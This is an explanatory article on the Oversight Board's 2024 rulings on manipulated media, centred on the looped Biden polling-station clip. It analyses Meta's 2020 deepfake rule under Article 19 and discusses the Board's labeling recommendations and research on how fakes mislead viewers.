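# The Oversight Board's rulings on AI-generated and manipulated media

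## The Oversight Board, Article 19 and Meta's 2020 rule on manipulated media

The Oversight Board is a body of outside experts that reviews decisions by Meta, the company behind Facebook, Instagram and Threads, to remove posts or leave them up. Meta, then called Facebook, set it up in 2020. In 2024 the Board ruled twice on manipulated media, meaning images, video or audio that someone has altered or generated so that people may take them for authentic. *Altered Video of President Biden* (2024), published in February, dealt with a seven-second clip edited to make the president appear to touch his adult granddaughter's chest inappropriately. The Board let Meta leave the clip up. *Explicit AI Images of Female Public Figures* (2024), published in July, dealt with two AI-generated nude pictures, one resembling a famous woman from India and the other a famous woman from the United States. The Board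 held that neither picture belonged on Meta's platforms.

Across the rulings, the Board asked Meta to label most media that only mislead and to remove sexual images made without the consent of the person shown. It assessed both kinds of content under Article 19 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights (ICCPR), which protects freedom of expression and sets the conditions for restricting it. In the Biden ruling, the Board also called Meta's 2020 rule on manipulated media incoherent.

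### How a case reaches the Board

A user who disagrees with Meta's decision to remove their post, or to leave up a post they reported, must first ask Meta to review the decision. If that appeal fails, the Oversight Board's bylaws (2025) give the user fifteen days to appeal to the Board. Meta can also refer cases itself.

The Biden case began when a user reported the clip as hate speech. Meta closed the report automatically without any review. The user appealed, a human reviewer left the clip up, and the user then took the case to the Board. In the American image case, Meta had removed the picture automatically, and the user who posted it wanted it restored.

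The Board chooses which cases to hear. A committee of its members decides by majority vote, normally within 90 days of the appeal. The Oversight Board's charter (2023) directs the committee toward cases with the greatest potential to guide later decisions and policies. A post with about 30 views and no shares could therefore lead to a ruling on a whole policy.

The Board's staff then assign the case to a panel of five, including at least one member from the region that the post mainly affects. The Board does not publish the panelists' names. The panel can question Meta, consult outside researchers and read public comments. It asked Meta eight questions in the Biden case and thirteen in the image cases, and the Board received 49 public comments in the former and 88 in the latter. Every panelist has to vote. If they can't agree, the majority decides, and the written decision also gives the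 dissenters' reasons, attributed only to "a minority".

The panel's draft goes to all the members. Any of them can raise questions, and a majority of the full Board can send the case to a new panel. The bylaws cited here date from June 2025 and are newer than both rulings, but a note at the end of the Biden ruling describes the same arrangement, in which five members prepare a decision and a majority of the Board approves it. The Board aims to finish a standard case within 90 days of announcing it. Expedited cases have a 30-day limit and skip the full-Board vote. The Biden post went up in May 2023, and the ruling came out the following February. A procedure like this can change the rules for later fakes, but it can't catch a fake while it is spreading.

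Meta funds the Oversight Board through a trust. In *An Update on Building a Global Oversight Board* (2019), Facebook committed an initial $130 million to the trust, enough for roughly six years. Meta also appoints the trustees, who may remove a board member for breaking the code of conduct. The charter forbids them to remove a member over how that member decided a case.

### What binds Meta

The Board's decision on the post itself binds Meta, which has seven days to carry it out unless doing so could break the law. Meta must also check for identical content in a parallel context and treat it the same way where it has the technical and operational means.

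The Board's policy recommendations do not bind Meta. Meta must respond to them publicly within 60 days, but it can refuse them. The first bylaws allowed 30 days, as Facebook (2020) explained in *Preparing the Way Forward for Facebook's Oversight Board*. Meta says it has implemented every decision and most of the recommendations.

The advisory part of a ruling can matter more than the binding part. In the Biden case, the binding part left one obscure post up, but the Board also made three recommendations for rewriting Meta's manipulated-media rule for everyone. Meta's page on the case, *Altered Video of President Biden*, lists all three as accepted in full and schedules the end of removals under the old rule for July 2024. The Board's earlier decisions also carry weight in its later cases, since under the charter members are to treat them as "highly persuasive" where the facts or policies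 are similar.

The Board cannot hear appeals against the accuracy ratings that independent fact-checking organizations give to posts. This limit matters for manipulated media because, at the time of the Biden ruling, Meta relied on these organizations to deal with much of the misleading material on its platforms.

### Article 19 and the three-part test

The charter directs the Board to judge posts by Meta's content policies and values, and to pay particular attention to human rights norms on free expression when it considers a removal. The Board considers Article 19 because of this second requirement.

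The second paragraph of Article 19 protects expression of "all kinds". To determine how far that protection extends, the Oversight Board relies on General Comment 34, the UN Human Rights Committee's 2011 interpretation of Article 19. In the Biden ruling, the Board read the comment as protecting "deeply offensive" speech (paragraph 11), insults to public figures (paragraph 38) and opinions that may be mistaken (paragraph 49). Under paragraph 13 of the comment, speech about political issues, candidates and elected representatives has particularly high value, and under paragraph 20, free expression is essential to public affairs and to an effective right to vote. These principles favor protecting a crude video that attacks a president.

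The third paragraph of Article 19 permits restrictions, on conditions that lawyers call the three-part test. A restriction has to pass every part.

*Legality* concerns the wording of the rule. Paragraph 25 of the General Comment requires that people be able to find the rule and understand it well enough to adjust their conduct to it. The rule must also give those who apply it enough guidance to tell permitted speech from forbidden speech, so that they can't enforce it at whim. A ban on "harmful videos" with no further definition would fail both requirements.

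*Legitimate aim* means that a restriction must serve one of the aims listed in the Covenant, which in both rulings is protecting "the rights of others". Under paragraph 28, these rights include those in the Covenant and in international human rights law more generally, such as privacy and the right to vote. Citing paragraphs 47 and 49, the Board holds that keeping people from being misled is not a sufficient aim by itself, so a rule about fakes must also serve another aim.

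*Necessity and proportionality* concern the means of restriction. Under paragraph 33, a restriction is unnecessary if the same protection is available without restricting expression. Paragraph 34 adds that the measure must be suited to its protective purpose, be the "least intrusive instrument" that could achieve it, and be proportionate to the interest at stake. This part depends on the previous one, because nobody can judge whether a label would work as well as a removal until the harm the removal is meant to prevent has been stated.

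Article 19 binds states, so the Board applies it to Meta through two other documents. The first is the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, a voluntary framework that the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011. The second is Meta's 2021 Corporate Human Rights Policy, in which the company committed to respect human rights in line with those principles. On this account, the Board is interpreting Meta's own promise. The Board also relies on the UN Special Rapporteur on freedom of expression, who argued that companies lack the obligations of governments but have enough impact that they should "assess the same kind of questions" about their users' speech. The Board accepts that companies and governments are not identical and that Meta may legitimately remove some content for this reason. Whether Article 19 suits a private platform at all is still disputed.

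### The rule of 2020

On May 22, 2019, a Facebook page called Politics WatchDog posted a clip in which Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, seemed to slur her words. The fact-checking organization PolitiFact reported that Rudy Giuliani, President Trump's personal attorney, shared it with a remark about her "bizarre" speech pattern. According to Snopes' *Does This Video Show Nancy Pelosi Drunk and Slurring Her Speech?*, somebody had slowed footage of a real event to about 75 percent of its original speed and apparently adjusted the pitch too, perhaps to hide the deepening of her voice. One version drew millions of views.

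Facebook kept the clip up even after two of its fact-checking partners rated it false. According to NDTV, the company told The Washington Post that it had no policy requiring posts to be true, and that it would show the clip far less often in people's feeds and add a small information box. The company later said it had moved too slowly to limit the clip's reach, according to BNN Bloomberg (2020).

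On June 7 the artist Bill Posters put a video on Instagram in which a fabricated Mark Zuckerberg, the company's chief executive, sat at a desk beneath a news banner and talked about his control of people's stolen data. PolitiFact compared it with the Pelosi clip and drew a distinction that is still standard. The Zuckerberg video was a deepfake, which is realistic media of a person made or altered with AI, while the Pelosi clip was a cheap fake, which takes only ordinary editing such as cutting, looping or slowing. TheJournal.ie quoted Hany Farid, a digital forensics expert at the University of California, as saying of the Pelosi clip that "anybody can do this". Both terms describe how someone made a video, so they don't indicate how many people it will fool.

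Later that month Zuckerberg said there was a good case for treating deepfakes as a separate category, according to *'Deepfakes' pose conundrum for Facebook, Zuckerberg says* (2019). He wanted any rule to be narrow. *Mark Zuckerberg: Facebook is Working on a Policy for Policing Deepfake Videos* (Abril, 2019) reported that he worried Facebook might delete news clips because the people in them felt misrepresented.

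The rule arrived in January 2020, at the start of a presidential election year. Newcomb (2020), in *Facebook Deepfake Video Ban May Set Off 'Cat and Mouse' Game*, presented it as an attempt to show regulators that the company was cracking down. As Facebook (2020) announced it, after conversations with more than 50 experts, the company would remove a video that met all of these conditions:

- Someone had edited or synthesized it, "beyond adjustments for clarity or quality", in ways that an average person would not notice.
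- It would probably lead a viewer to believe that someone in the video had spoken words which that person never spoke.
- It was "the product of artificial intelligence or machine learning", which had merged, replaced or superimposed content so that the result looked authentic.

Parody and satire were exempt, as was video edited only to leave out words or change their order. The November 2020 revision of the entry in the Community Standards, the company's published rulebook, had nearly the same conditions and exemptions (Meta, 2020).

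This rule would not have covered the Pelosi clip, because the clip involved no AI and Pelosi had said every word in it. The Daily Dot reported that another slowed video of her appeared on Facebook more than a year after the first and stayed up with a fact-checker's warning. A company spokesperson nonetheless cited the earlier incident as a reason Facebook had spelled out which manipulated media it removes. The rule also left out photographs, audio, and any video that showed a person doing something they never did. The Biden clip fell outside the rule because of this last omission and the AI condition.

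Monika Bickert, Meta's head of content policy, defended the rule's narrow scope before Congress that week. In her *Testimony of Monika Bickert* (2020), she said the rule was aimed at "the most sophisticated attempts to mislead people" and that other rules covered the rest. For example, a synthesized nude video of a celebrity would break the nudity policy. Sexual deepfakes thus fell under separate rules from the beginning, and the Board's two 2024 rulings concern different parts of Meta's rulebook.

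Facebook also said it left other fakes up because, if it deleted every video that fact-checkers rated false, people would still find them elsewhere on the internet, whereas a label would at least give viewers context. In 2024 the Board argued for labels in much the same way, but for the one class of video that Facebook had chosen to delete.

### What a platform can do with a post

The third part of the test requires the least intrusive measure that works, so the number of measures matters. They are listed below, roughly from mildest to harshest.

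- A label tells viewers that someone altered or generated the media, and leaves the post fully visible.
- Lower ranking, or demotion, makes the post appear further down in people's feeds, so fewer of them see it.
- A warning screen covers the image or video until the viewer clicks through.
- An age limit closes the post to younger users and keeps it open to adults.
- Removal takes the post down. Meta can extend it to copies through a Media Matching Service bank, a store of digital fingerprints of banned images that finds and deletes matches automatically.
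- An account penalty falls on the person who posted. It can be a strike, which is a mark against the account, or the loss of the account altogether. Bickert told Congress that Pages repeatedly sharing false material would also lose reach, and eventually the ability to advertise and earn money.

Meta often combines these measures. When a fact-checker rated a video "false" or "altered", the company both covered it with a warning screen and demoted it. The ranking of the measures by severity is also debatable in places. Demotion leaves the post up, but in the Biden ruling the Oversight Board objected that Meta demoted posts without telling users or letting them appeal, whereas users can at least see a label on their post.

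## The altered Biden video: reasons to leave it up and reasons to remove it

On October 29, 2022, President Biden voted early in the midterm elections at a polling station in Wilmington, Delaware. His granddaughter Natalie, who had just turned 18, voted for the first time. Cercone (2024) reviewed the news footage for PolitiFact in *Facebook post distorts images of President Joe Biden, granddaughter*. People nearby applauded when Natalie stepped out of the voting booth. She later stuck an "I voted" sticker on her grandfather's jacket, and he asked which side she wanted hers on. She pointed to her upper left chest, and he placed the sticker there and gave her a quick kiss on the cheek in front of reporters, poll workers and other voters.

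Someone later cut the footage to seven seconds and looped it, so that the president's hand keeps returning to his granddaughter's chest. According to the Oversight Board, posts with the altered clip went viral in January 2023. Several Twitter users had shared an edited version as proof of groping. In *No, Joe Biden did not grope his granddaughter; viral video is clipped*, published that month, Alam (2023) traced it back to NBC News footage.

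In May 2023, about 18 months before the next presidential election, a Facebook user posted the copy of the video that became the Board's case. It was set to a few seconds of Pharoahe Monch's song "Simon Says", with the line "Girls rub on your titties". In the caption, the user called Biden "a sick pedophile" and his voters "mentally unwell". That same month Czopek (2023), in *This video doesn't prove Joe Biden had an inappropriate relationship*, debunked a different fake, which spliced a 2019 Biden interview into scenes from the television show *To Catch a Predator*. Czopek noted that Biden had faced such attacks for years and that PolitiFact had found no credible evidence for them.

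The post drew about 30 views and no reactions, comments or shares. A user reported it, but Meta closed the report without reviewing it. A human reviewer then left the post up, and the user appealed to the Board, complaining of a "blatantly manipulated video". On February 5, 2024, the Board upheld Meta's decision to leave the post up, though some members would have removed it.

### What Meta's rules allowed

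On its page about the Oversight Board case, Meta explains why the post broke none of three rules. The hate speech rule forbade calling someone a sexual predator only if the attack targeted them for a protected characteristic, such as race, religion or sex, and this one did not. Meta's 2020 Manipulated Media policy applied only to AI-made videos that made someone appear to say something they hadn't said. This clip was edited without AI and misrepresented something Biden did. The bullying rule allowed criminal allegations against any adult, even if they expressed contempt. Meta classed "pedophile" as the allegation and "sick" as the contempt.

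The majority of the Board agreed with Meta. The clip was not made with AI and did not invent speech, and either fact was enough to put it outside the Manipulated Media policy. The Board also pointed out that the policy dealt with edits an average person would miss, whereas anyone can see this footage jumping back and forth. Meta had told the Board that its reviewers identify such edits by looking for odd pixelation when a head turns, lips out of step with the sound, or a disclaimer in the caption. The majority accepted that the clip might still mislead people about what happened at the polling station, but thought hidden alterations would not be the cause.

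The minority thought the clip might fall within the spirit of the policy because it could mislead an average user. This is hard to defend, because the legality part of the three-part test requires that people be able to tell in advance what a rule forbids. Someone who read the policy in May 2023 would have learned that it covered AI and false speech, but not ordinary edits of a person's actions. The Board found the policy badly drafted, but it is unfair for a company to make up for a bad rule by enforcing its spirit against a user who followed its wording.

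The caption is a harder case. Meta's bullying rule protects even public figures from some attacks, including "attacks through derogatory terms related to sexual activity". "Sick pedophile" looks like such an attack, but there is an exception for criminal allegations. The majority found that the exception applied because the phrase contained an allegation that was part of the discussion of a public figure.

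The minority read the caption and the video together. In their view, adding footage doctored to support the claim that Biden is a pedophile turned a criminal allegation into a malicious personal attack, and they would have removed the post under the bullying rule.

The wording of Meta's exception, as the company described it, supports the majority, because it doesn't require an allegation to be true or made in good faith. The reason for having such an exception is that reviewers at Meta usually can't know whether someone committed a crime, and requiring proof would silence victims along with liars. That is a weak reason to protect this accusation, because anyone could compare the clip with the original broadcast and see that the supposed evidence was false.

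### The minority's case under Article 19

The Board scattered the minority's reasons across its ruling. *Oversight Board Case of Altered Video of President Biden*, a case analysis by Columbia University's Global Freedom of Expression, presents them together, which makes them more persuasive.

The argument for removal starts from the idea that video makes an insult more believable. Readers can discount a stranger who types that the president is a pedophile, but footage of his hand on a young woman's chest seems to let them check for themselves. The whole Board accepted the general point, writing that pictures, and especially video and audio, "impart a false veneer of credibility". The minority concluded that a false video which viewers might take as evidence of a serious crime is not protected speech, is defamatory, and directly harms the integrity of the electoral process. They also concluded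 that measures milder than removal would not prevent these harms.

Part of the minority's argument goes too far, since falsehood alone does not put a statement outside Article 19. But the minority don't need that step, because the article's third paragraph lists other people's rights and reputations among the things a restriction may protect. Fabricated proof of sexual abuse attacks a reputation about as directly as a video can. On this reading, the clip is protected expression, but a platform could still have grounds to restrict it if the restriction also passes the rest of the test. The majority did not answer the point about defamation in their published reasons.

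The electoral argument for removal is weaker, because the clip gave nobody false information about when or how to vote. Axios' *Oversight board urges Meta to revise its policy on manipulated media* mentions New Hampshire robocalls that did something close to that the month before the ruling, when an AI-altered Biden voice told people there was no need to vote in the state's primary. The looped clip could affect an election only by lowering voters' opinion of a candidate. Honest campaigning does that too, so the complaint must be about the deception, and whether deception alone can justify a restriction is a separate question.

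Neither side considered Natalie Biden, the president's granddaughter, in its published reasons. She held no office, and the clip and its soundtrack presented her first vote as a sexual scene. The majority relied on the wide latitude that Article 19 gives to attacks on politicians. That is a good reason for the president to tolerate a great deal, but it is less clear why she should.

In the Oversight Board's press statement, co-chair Michael McConnell argued that political speech needs firm protection, sometimes including claims that are "disputed and even false, but not demonstrably harmful". The Board also warned in its ruling that removals can "sow distrust and fuel accusations of coverup and bias". This concern applies with some force to a post accusing a sitting president of a crime, because followers who already believe the accusation may well take the post's removal as confirmation.

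### Can people see the edit and still believe the event?

The majority's point about obviousness depends on the assumption that an edit viewers notice is much less dangerous than one they miss. Experiments give some reason to doubt this.

In *Beyond Credibility*, Weikmann, Egelhofer and Lecheler (2025) showed 802 people in Austria one of four versions of a Facebook post about Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission. One group saw a real interview clip with an accurate caption. Another saw the same clip with a false caption claiming that she welcomed only Christian refugees from Ukraine. A third saw that false caption with a cheap fake, which the researchers made by splicing in audio from her other interviews, and the last group saw a deepfake.

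Viewers rated the cheap fake less credible than the real clip, 3.28 against 3.78 on a seven-point scale. Participants could generally tell which parts of the post someone had tampered with when asked at the end. Yet the cheap fake strengthened viewers' belief that von der Leyen favored Christian refugees, at 4.25 against 3.47 for the real clip.

But belief in three other false statements about EU refugee policy did not rise significantly, and the cheap fake, unlike the deepfake, did not significantly lower people's opinion of von der Leyen's integrity. The experiment therefore supports the minority's argument about reputation less than their argument about misleading people. The comparison with the Biden video is also imperfect, because spliced audio is harder to notice than a looping picture and most Austrians presumably had milder feelings about von der Leyen than Americans have about Biden.

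*The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* (Clark and Lewandowsky, 2026) reports three experiments that came closer to the accusation in the Biden post, using videos in which an invented person confesses to wrongdoing. In the first two, a local official admits taking a bribe, and in the third, a vegan influencer admits eating meat. Some participants first read a warning about deepfakes, which in most cases said that the video they were about to see was fake. Among those who had seen a warning and agreed that the video was fake, about half still judged the person guilty based on the video (28 of 52, 21 of 47 and 15 of 30 in the three experiments). Among people who watched a version of the bribery video with the incriminating words drowned out, 10 to 12 percent did so.

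Those effects are large, but the people in the videos were fictional, and Clark and Lewandowsky concede that this may have affected participants' answers. A participant with no other information might reasonably treat the confession as part of the story. Someone who sees a video of the president on Facebook has other sources of information about him and usually a settled opinion of him.

A viewer could also notice the loop and still believe the groping for a simpler reason. Television viewers see replays constantly and take them as a closer look at something that really happened. They might assume that somebody had repeated the moment in the Biden clip to make it easier to see. Research on slow motion, another edit that nobody hides, gives this idea mixed support. *The impact of video speed on the decision-making process of sports officials* reports that referees chose harsher penalties for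 high-impact tackles when they watched them slowed down. *Is the perception of intent by association football officials influenced by video* reports that playback speed made no significant difference to how intentional elite officials judged an action to be. The second study left open whether playback speed would affect ordinary viewers, and neither study was about loops.

A later post suggests that the loop was hardly necessary to make the accusation. In March 2024, six weeks after the ruling, Cercone checked a Facebook post that used two screenshots from the polling-station video. In one, Biden's hand appears to be on his granddaughter's chest, and in the other he appears to kiss her on the mouth. A third image, a scene from the film *The Big Lebowski*, carried the text "His granddaughter, dude." The post is awkward for the majority because it shows that a person can be misled without any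 hidden editing. It is also awkward for the minority, because if two well-chosen frames do similar damage, the doctoring it strongly objected to is not essential to the harm.

On balance, the majority's point that the edit was obvious shows that the clip fell outside the old policy, which was about disguised edits. It does not show that the clip was harmless, and the majority would have read the policy the same way without that point.

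### Does it matter that only 30 people saw it?

The low view count helps to explain why this post had no fact-checker's label when other copies did. Meta ranks posts for fact-checking partly by how fast they spread, and this one was not spreading. Fact-checkers had already rated many posts with the same video, but Meta did not apply those ratings to this post because its caption was different. If fact-checkers rate a video alone, Meta labels nearly identical copies whatever their captions. If they rate the whole post, as they had with the earlier copies, Meta labels only posts that match in both video and caption.

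Meta was cautious because people also share fakes to expose them, and a label or removal applied automatically to every copy of the video would affect their posts too.

The Board used the small audience only to excuse the lack of a fact-check. It was right not to treat the 30 views as a reason the post complied with the rules, because users can't know in advance how many people will see a post. Audience size matters more to proportionality, which depends on how much harm a restriction would prevent. Here the small audience supports the majority, since a post that nobody shared can have done very little harm to Biden's reputation and had no measurable effect on an election.

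The post's lack of response may matter as much as its lack of viewers. *How persuasive are political cheapfakes disseminated via social media?* (Hameleers, van der Meer and Vliegenthart, 2025) reports two online experiments with 874 and 733 participants. Edited videos were no more credible than disinformation in text or still images, but they could mislead people and damage the targeted politician when other users appeared to endorse them. The May 2023 post had no endorsements, while the viral copies presumably had many.

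So the minority's argument is about the clip itself, and this copy was a poor test of it. A ruling against the post, which had 30 views, might have affected other copies, because Meta must consider applying the Board's decisions to identical content in a parallel context. But it might not have covered the viral copies, which mattered most, because they lacked this caption and soundtrack.

### What the decision rests on

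The Board upheld Meta's decision "based on the Community Standards as they now exist". The binding part of the ruling therefore settles only that Meta's rules at the time did not require it to remove this post.

The Board also wrote that leaving the post up was consistent with Meta's human rights responsibilities, but it never applied the three-part test to the removal of this particular clip. Under legality, it examined how Meta had worded and published the Manipulated Media policy; under legitimate aim, the policy's purpose; and under necessity, whether Meta should enforce the policy by removing videos or labeling them. It then returned to the post in a short paragraph, in which the majority upheld Meta's decision "for the preceding reasons" and the minority dissented. Most of the Article 19 analysis supports the Board's nonbinding recommendations for a new policy.

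This limits the ruling's value as a precedent, since Meta soon agreed to stop removing videos under the old policy. The majority's reading of the bullying rule may last longer, because the Board did not ask Meta to change the exception for criminal allegations. A user who posts doctored evidence of a politician committing a crime can still cite the exception.

The ruling also leaves some doubt about how Meta should treat the same clip under a better policy. According to the Oversight Board's press statement, Meta was right to leave the post up but should label such content as manipulated in the future. Yet the Board had just found that users can easily see the alteration, so they would learn nothing new from such a label. They would still need to know that Natalie Biden had asked her grandfather to put the sticker there.

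## Why the Board called Meta's rule incoherent, and what Meta said for it

Meta's 2020 policy covered only videos made with AI that showed people saying things they hadn't said. In its ruling, the Oversight Board called the policy's scope incoherent "in both policy and technical terms" and "too narrow to meet any conceivable objective". Co-chair Michael McConnell said in the Board's press statement that "the policy makes little sense."

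Meta did have reasons for these limits, though some were much better than others.

### Words only

Meta told the Board that when it introduced the rule, it considered videos of people speaking the most misleading kind and the easiest to detect reliably. The point about detection is plausible, because a reviewer can check whether someone's lips match the sound. There is no such check for a fake punch or embrace, so the reviewer may have to find out what really happened.

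The Board did not decide whether Meta had been right in 2020. It doubted that the reason still held, because the tools for faking things other than speech had improved and become easier to get. This answers only half of Meta's argument, since better tools make fake acts more convincing but hardly make them easier to detect.

On its Oversight Board case page, Meta accepted that fake acts are as important to address as fake speech. A similar gap later appeared in another of its rules. Meta explained in *AI-Generated Video of Female Campaigner* (2026) that it had left up an AI-generated video partly because its bullying rule against "unwanted manipulated imagery" did not cover invented conduct. According to the Oversight Board's *Public Comments Portal*, Meta said the rule was meant for edits that change how a person looks, such as their face or body. The Board overturned Meta's decision in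 September 2026.

### Video only

Meta gave a brief reason on its case page for leaving out audio, saying that in 2020 realistic AI content was rare and "the overarching concern was about videos". That explains why Meta thought of video first, but it doesn't justify excluding audio.

The Board pointed out that audio can contain fewer signs of tampering than video, so it may mislead people as much or more. McConnell thought the gap on audio was perhaps the most worrying, and called fake audio "one of the most potent forms of electoral disinformation". AP, reporting on the ruling, noted that fake recordings had already produced convincing impersonations.

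The limit also had odd results. Meta's *AI Video Faking UK Politician's Immigration Views* (2026) describes a Facebook album that included footage of a protester with a seemingly AI-generated voice praising Antifa, a left-wing anti-fascist movement. Under the 2020 policy, Meta would presumably have removed that clip if the voice was convincing, but the policy would not have applied if the user had posted the audio alone.

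### AI only

This limit has the best defense. Bickert told Congress that the rule was for the most sophisticated fakes. Meta would delete these because ordinary people had little hope of spotting them. For cruder fakes, she pointed to fact-checkers, who can trace an image with a reverse search, examine it with editing software, and call experts or government agencies.

Critics immediately objected that simple tools produced most of the manipulated media on Facebook and that fact-checking was too slow to contain it, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Facebook announces new policy on deepfakes & other manipulated media* (2020). Mathes (2024), in *The Oversight Board is right, Meta's manipulated media policy is woefully insufficient*, gives examples of altered videos that spread widely on Facebook with inconsistent labels or none. One appeared to show Biden at a dinner with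 a man in blackface, and another made him seem to fumble while presenting a veteran with the Medal of Honor. Mathes does not attribute either video to AI.

The Board sided with the critics. It found that fakes made without AI were more common, at least for now, and not necessarily less misleading, since most phones can now edit video. It also objected that nobody can reliably tell AI-made content from other content at the scale of Meta's platforms. Reviewers can't properly apply a rule that depends on how a video was made if they don't know how it was made.

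According to the Board, the experts it consulted and the public comments agreed "almost unanimously" that the rule should apply regardless of the technique used, with the UCL Digital Speech Lab cited as one example. Such a rule was possible, since Twitter had one. Its *Synthetic and manipulated media policy* (2023) applied to images, video, audio and GIFs that had been significantly and deceptively altered or fabricated with any tool, but only if they were likely to cause harm, such as widespread confusion on public issues.

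David Inserra and Jennifer Huddleston of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, made the best argument against extending the policy to simple edits. They pointed out that the Biden clip is real footage played more than once. Loops, short clips, GIFs and screenshots are common, and Instagram has a tool for making loops. If Meta acted against every simple edit that might mislead, it would have to judge a huge number of posts, including the clip of the presidential candidate Jeb Bush asking an audience to "please clap". Campaigns could report any unflattering clip of their candidate. People who really did behave badly on camera could also benefit if Meta considered the short clip showing it misleading.

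This gives Meta a reason to draw a line somewhere, but the use of AI is a very rough test for separating fakes that invent something from edits that only select from real footage. Inserra and Huddleston themselves note that people use AI to remove background noise or translate a voiceover, while someone with ordinary software can splice together a sentence that nobody spoke. The Biden loop is hard to classify under either approach, because every frame is real but the repeated touching never happened.

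If Meta wanted to remove the most sophisticated fakes, limiting the policy to AI served that aim. The policy's other limits did not, and the Board's charge of incoherence is hardest to answer for those. An AI-generated video of a candidate silently taking a bribe is just as sophisticated as one in which the candidate asks for it out loud, but Meta's policy covered only the second.

### Eight kinds of fake

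A fake can be video or audio, can be made with AI or ordinary methods, and can misrepresent what someone said or did. Meta's 2020 policy covered one of these eight combinations.

The table gives an example of each. The first five are real and the last three are invented. Not all of the real ones appeared on Facebook before the policy ended. One of them, from a 2025 Oversight Board ruling, is protest footage that someone had paired with chants for Rodrigo Duterte, a former president of the Philippines.

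| Format | Method | What it misrepresents | Example | Covered by the 2020 policy? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video | AI | Words | A British politician makes an inflammatory remark about refugees | Yes |
| Video | AI | Acts | A campaigner eats unhealthy food | No |
| Video | Ordinary editing | Words | Protesters seem to chant for Duterte | No |
| Video | Ordinary editing | Acts | President Biden seems to grope his granddaughter | No |
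| Audio | AI | Words | Biden's voice tells New Hampshire residents there is no need to vote in the primary | No |
| Audio | Ordinary methods | Words | An impressionist plays a mayor accepting a bribe in a "leaked" call | No |
| Audio | AI | Acts | Synthetic gunfire and screams pass for police shooting at a crowd | No |
| Audio | Ordinary methods | Acts | Booing from a football match drowns out a candidate's speech | No |

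Even the video in the first row would break the rule only if it were realistic enough to fool an average person and were not satire. Some of the other fakes might break different rules. Meta's ban on interfering with voting, for example, also applies to manipulated media and might have covered the New Hampshire recording.

The last two rows matter less because audio of an act is rare. It is seldom clear from sound alone who did what, so the person posting it usually has to explain it in a caption.

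The Board's first recommendation would bring all eight combinations into the policy, but some fakes still don't fit the scheme well. In the slowed Pelosi clip of 2019, for example, the editor changed only how she seemed to speak. Meta's *AI Generated Video in Iran-Israel conflict* (2025) describes a video of supposed damage to buildings in Haifa, where the deception did not depend on anyone's words or acts. The Board's recommendation refers to people saying or doing things, so it might miss that video if read literally. Meta avoided the problem in its current rule, *Misinformation*, which allows a label on any realistic image, video or audio that someone "digitally created or altered" if it is particularly likely to deceive the public on an important matter.

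### Faults in the wording

The Board also objected under the legality part of the three-part test. Meta had published the policy on a separate page and again within its Misinformation standard, with no link between the two and a different justification in each. On the separate page, Meta wrote only that manipulated media could mislead people. In the Misinformation standard, it added that such media can spread quickly and that, according to experts, further discussion often can't correct the false beliefs.

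The separate page also contained a mistake. The original announcement, which appears in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Facebook announces ban on manipulated media* (2020), required that AI had produced the video. When Meta rewrote this for its policy page, it made the use of AI part of what the video would "likely mislead an average person to believe". Taken literally, this meant Meta would remove a video only if it was likely to make viewers believe that AI had made it, so a deepfake that everyone took for genuine footage could stay up.

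The UCL Digital Speech Lab pointed this out, and the Board called it an apparent typographical or formatting error. Meta and the Board both read the rule as Meta had intended, so the mistake probably did little damage to enforcement, but it did mislead readers. *Recommendations and Comments on Oversight Board Case 2023-029-FB-UA* (2024), by ISD, a nonprofit that studies disinformation and extremism, repeats the faulty version as a description of what Meta bans. Ordinary users had little chance of working out the rule if specialists could copy the error without remarking on it.

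A third fault was that Meta had not made clear who could apply the policy. On the separate page, Meta stated that it needed "additional information and/or context to enforce" the rule, but it left this out of the Misinformation standard. The Board knew from earlier cases that Meta uses this phrase for rules that only its specialized teams enforce, after someone refers a post to them. The Board suggested that Meta state publicly whether the manipulated-media policy was one of these rules.

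This uncertainty is more serious than the botched sentence, because it affects whether reporting a fake can achieve anything. A human reviewer rejected the appeal against the Biden post. If only specialists could enforce the policy, that reviewer could not have used it to remove even a perfect deepfake, and the user who complained had no way of knowing this.

### The three recommendations

The Board asked Meta to do the following:

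1. Reconsider the scope of the policy so that it covers audio as well as video, invented acts as well as invented speech, and media that someone made or altered by any method.
2. Define, in a single unified policy, the harms it aims to prevent beyond users being misled, such as interference with the right to vote and to take part in public affairs.
3. Stop removing manipulated media that breaks no other rule, and instead label it as significantly altered and potentially misleading. Meta should attach the label to the media itself, for example at the bottom of a video, and apply it to every identical copy on the platform.

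The Board would count the third recommendation as implemented once Meta had launched the labels and reported how often it used them in the first 90 days.

The Board's first recommendation, to broaden Meta's narrow rule, makes much more sense together with its third, to label posts instead of removing them. Broadening the rule while still removing posts would have put a lot of ordinary political editing at risk of deletion. Under the Board's proposal, seven kinds of fake in the table above would become eligible for a label. The one kind Meta used to remove, convincing AI videos of invented speech, would be labeled instead, so the Board was asking Meta to be more lenient toward it.

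Some critics wanted a broader rule with removal as the penalty. ISD argued that Meta should remove any video it recognized as altered or purposely misleading, regardless of how many people had seen it or how obvious the edit was. Adam Schiff, then a Democratic congressman from California, had complained to the Board that leaving the Biden video up encouraged people to use cheap fakes in the 2024 election, according to CyberScoop.

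But they did not all want the same rule. ISD would have kept Meta's exemption for videos edited only to omit words or change their order. Paterson (2023), in *Media Matters calls on Meta to expand and enforce its policies*, treated that exemption as a loophole. Paterson's view is more convincing, because an editor can reverse the meaning of a sentence by cutting the word "not". The Board did not mention the exemption in its recommendations, although it would be hard to reconcile with a policy that covers every method of alteration.

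The recommendations also leave part of the Cato Institute's objection unanswered. Inserra and Huddleston preferred labels to removal, but warned that people would stop paying attention if Meta labeled every altered picture, including those with a simple filter, and that Meta would seem to be choosing sides if it labeled only some. The Board recommended labeling only media that is "significantly" altered and may mislead, but it did not define "significantly", so someone at Meta would still have to decide whether a loop or a cropped clip qualifies. But a wrong decision about a label would do less damage than a wrongful deletion, which is a good reason to prefer the Board's version.

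### Why leave out photographs?

The Board criticized Meta for limiting its policy to video and wrote that the rules should in principle apply to all media, including photographs. But it recommended leaving photographs out "at this point".

The Board did not recommend adding photographs right away because doing so could greatly enlarge the policy and make it harder to enforce consistently. If Meta labeled only a small share of altered media, people might assume that everything without a label was genuine. Meta had also shown the Board, in an earlier case about COVID-19 misinformation, that labels become less effective over time, possibly because people see too many of them. The Board asked Meta to research manipulated photographs and consider including them later.

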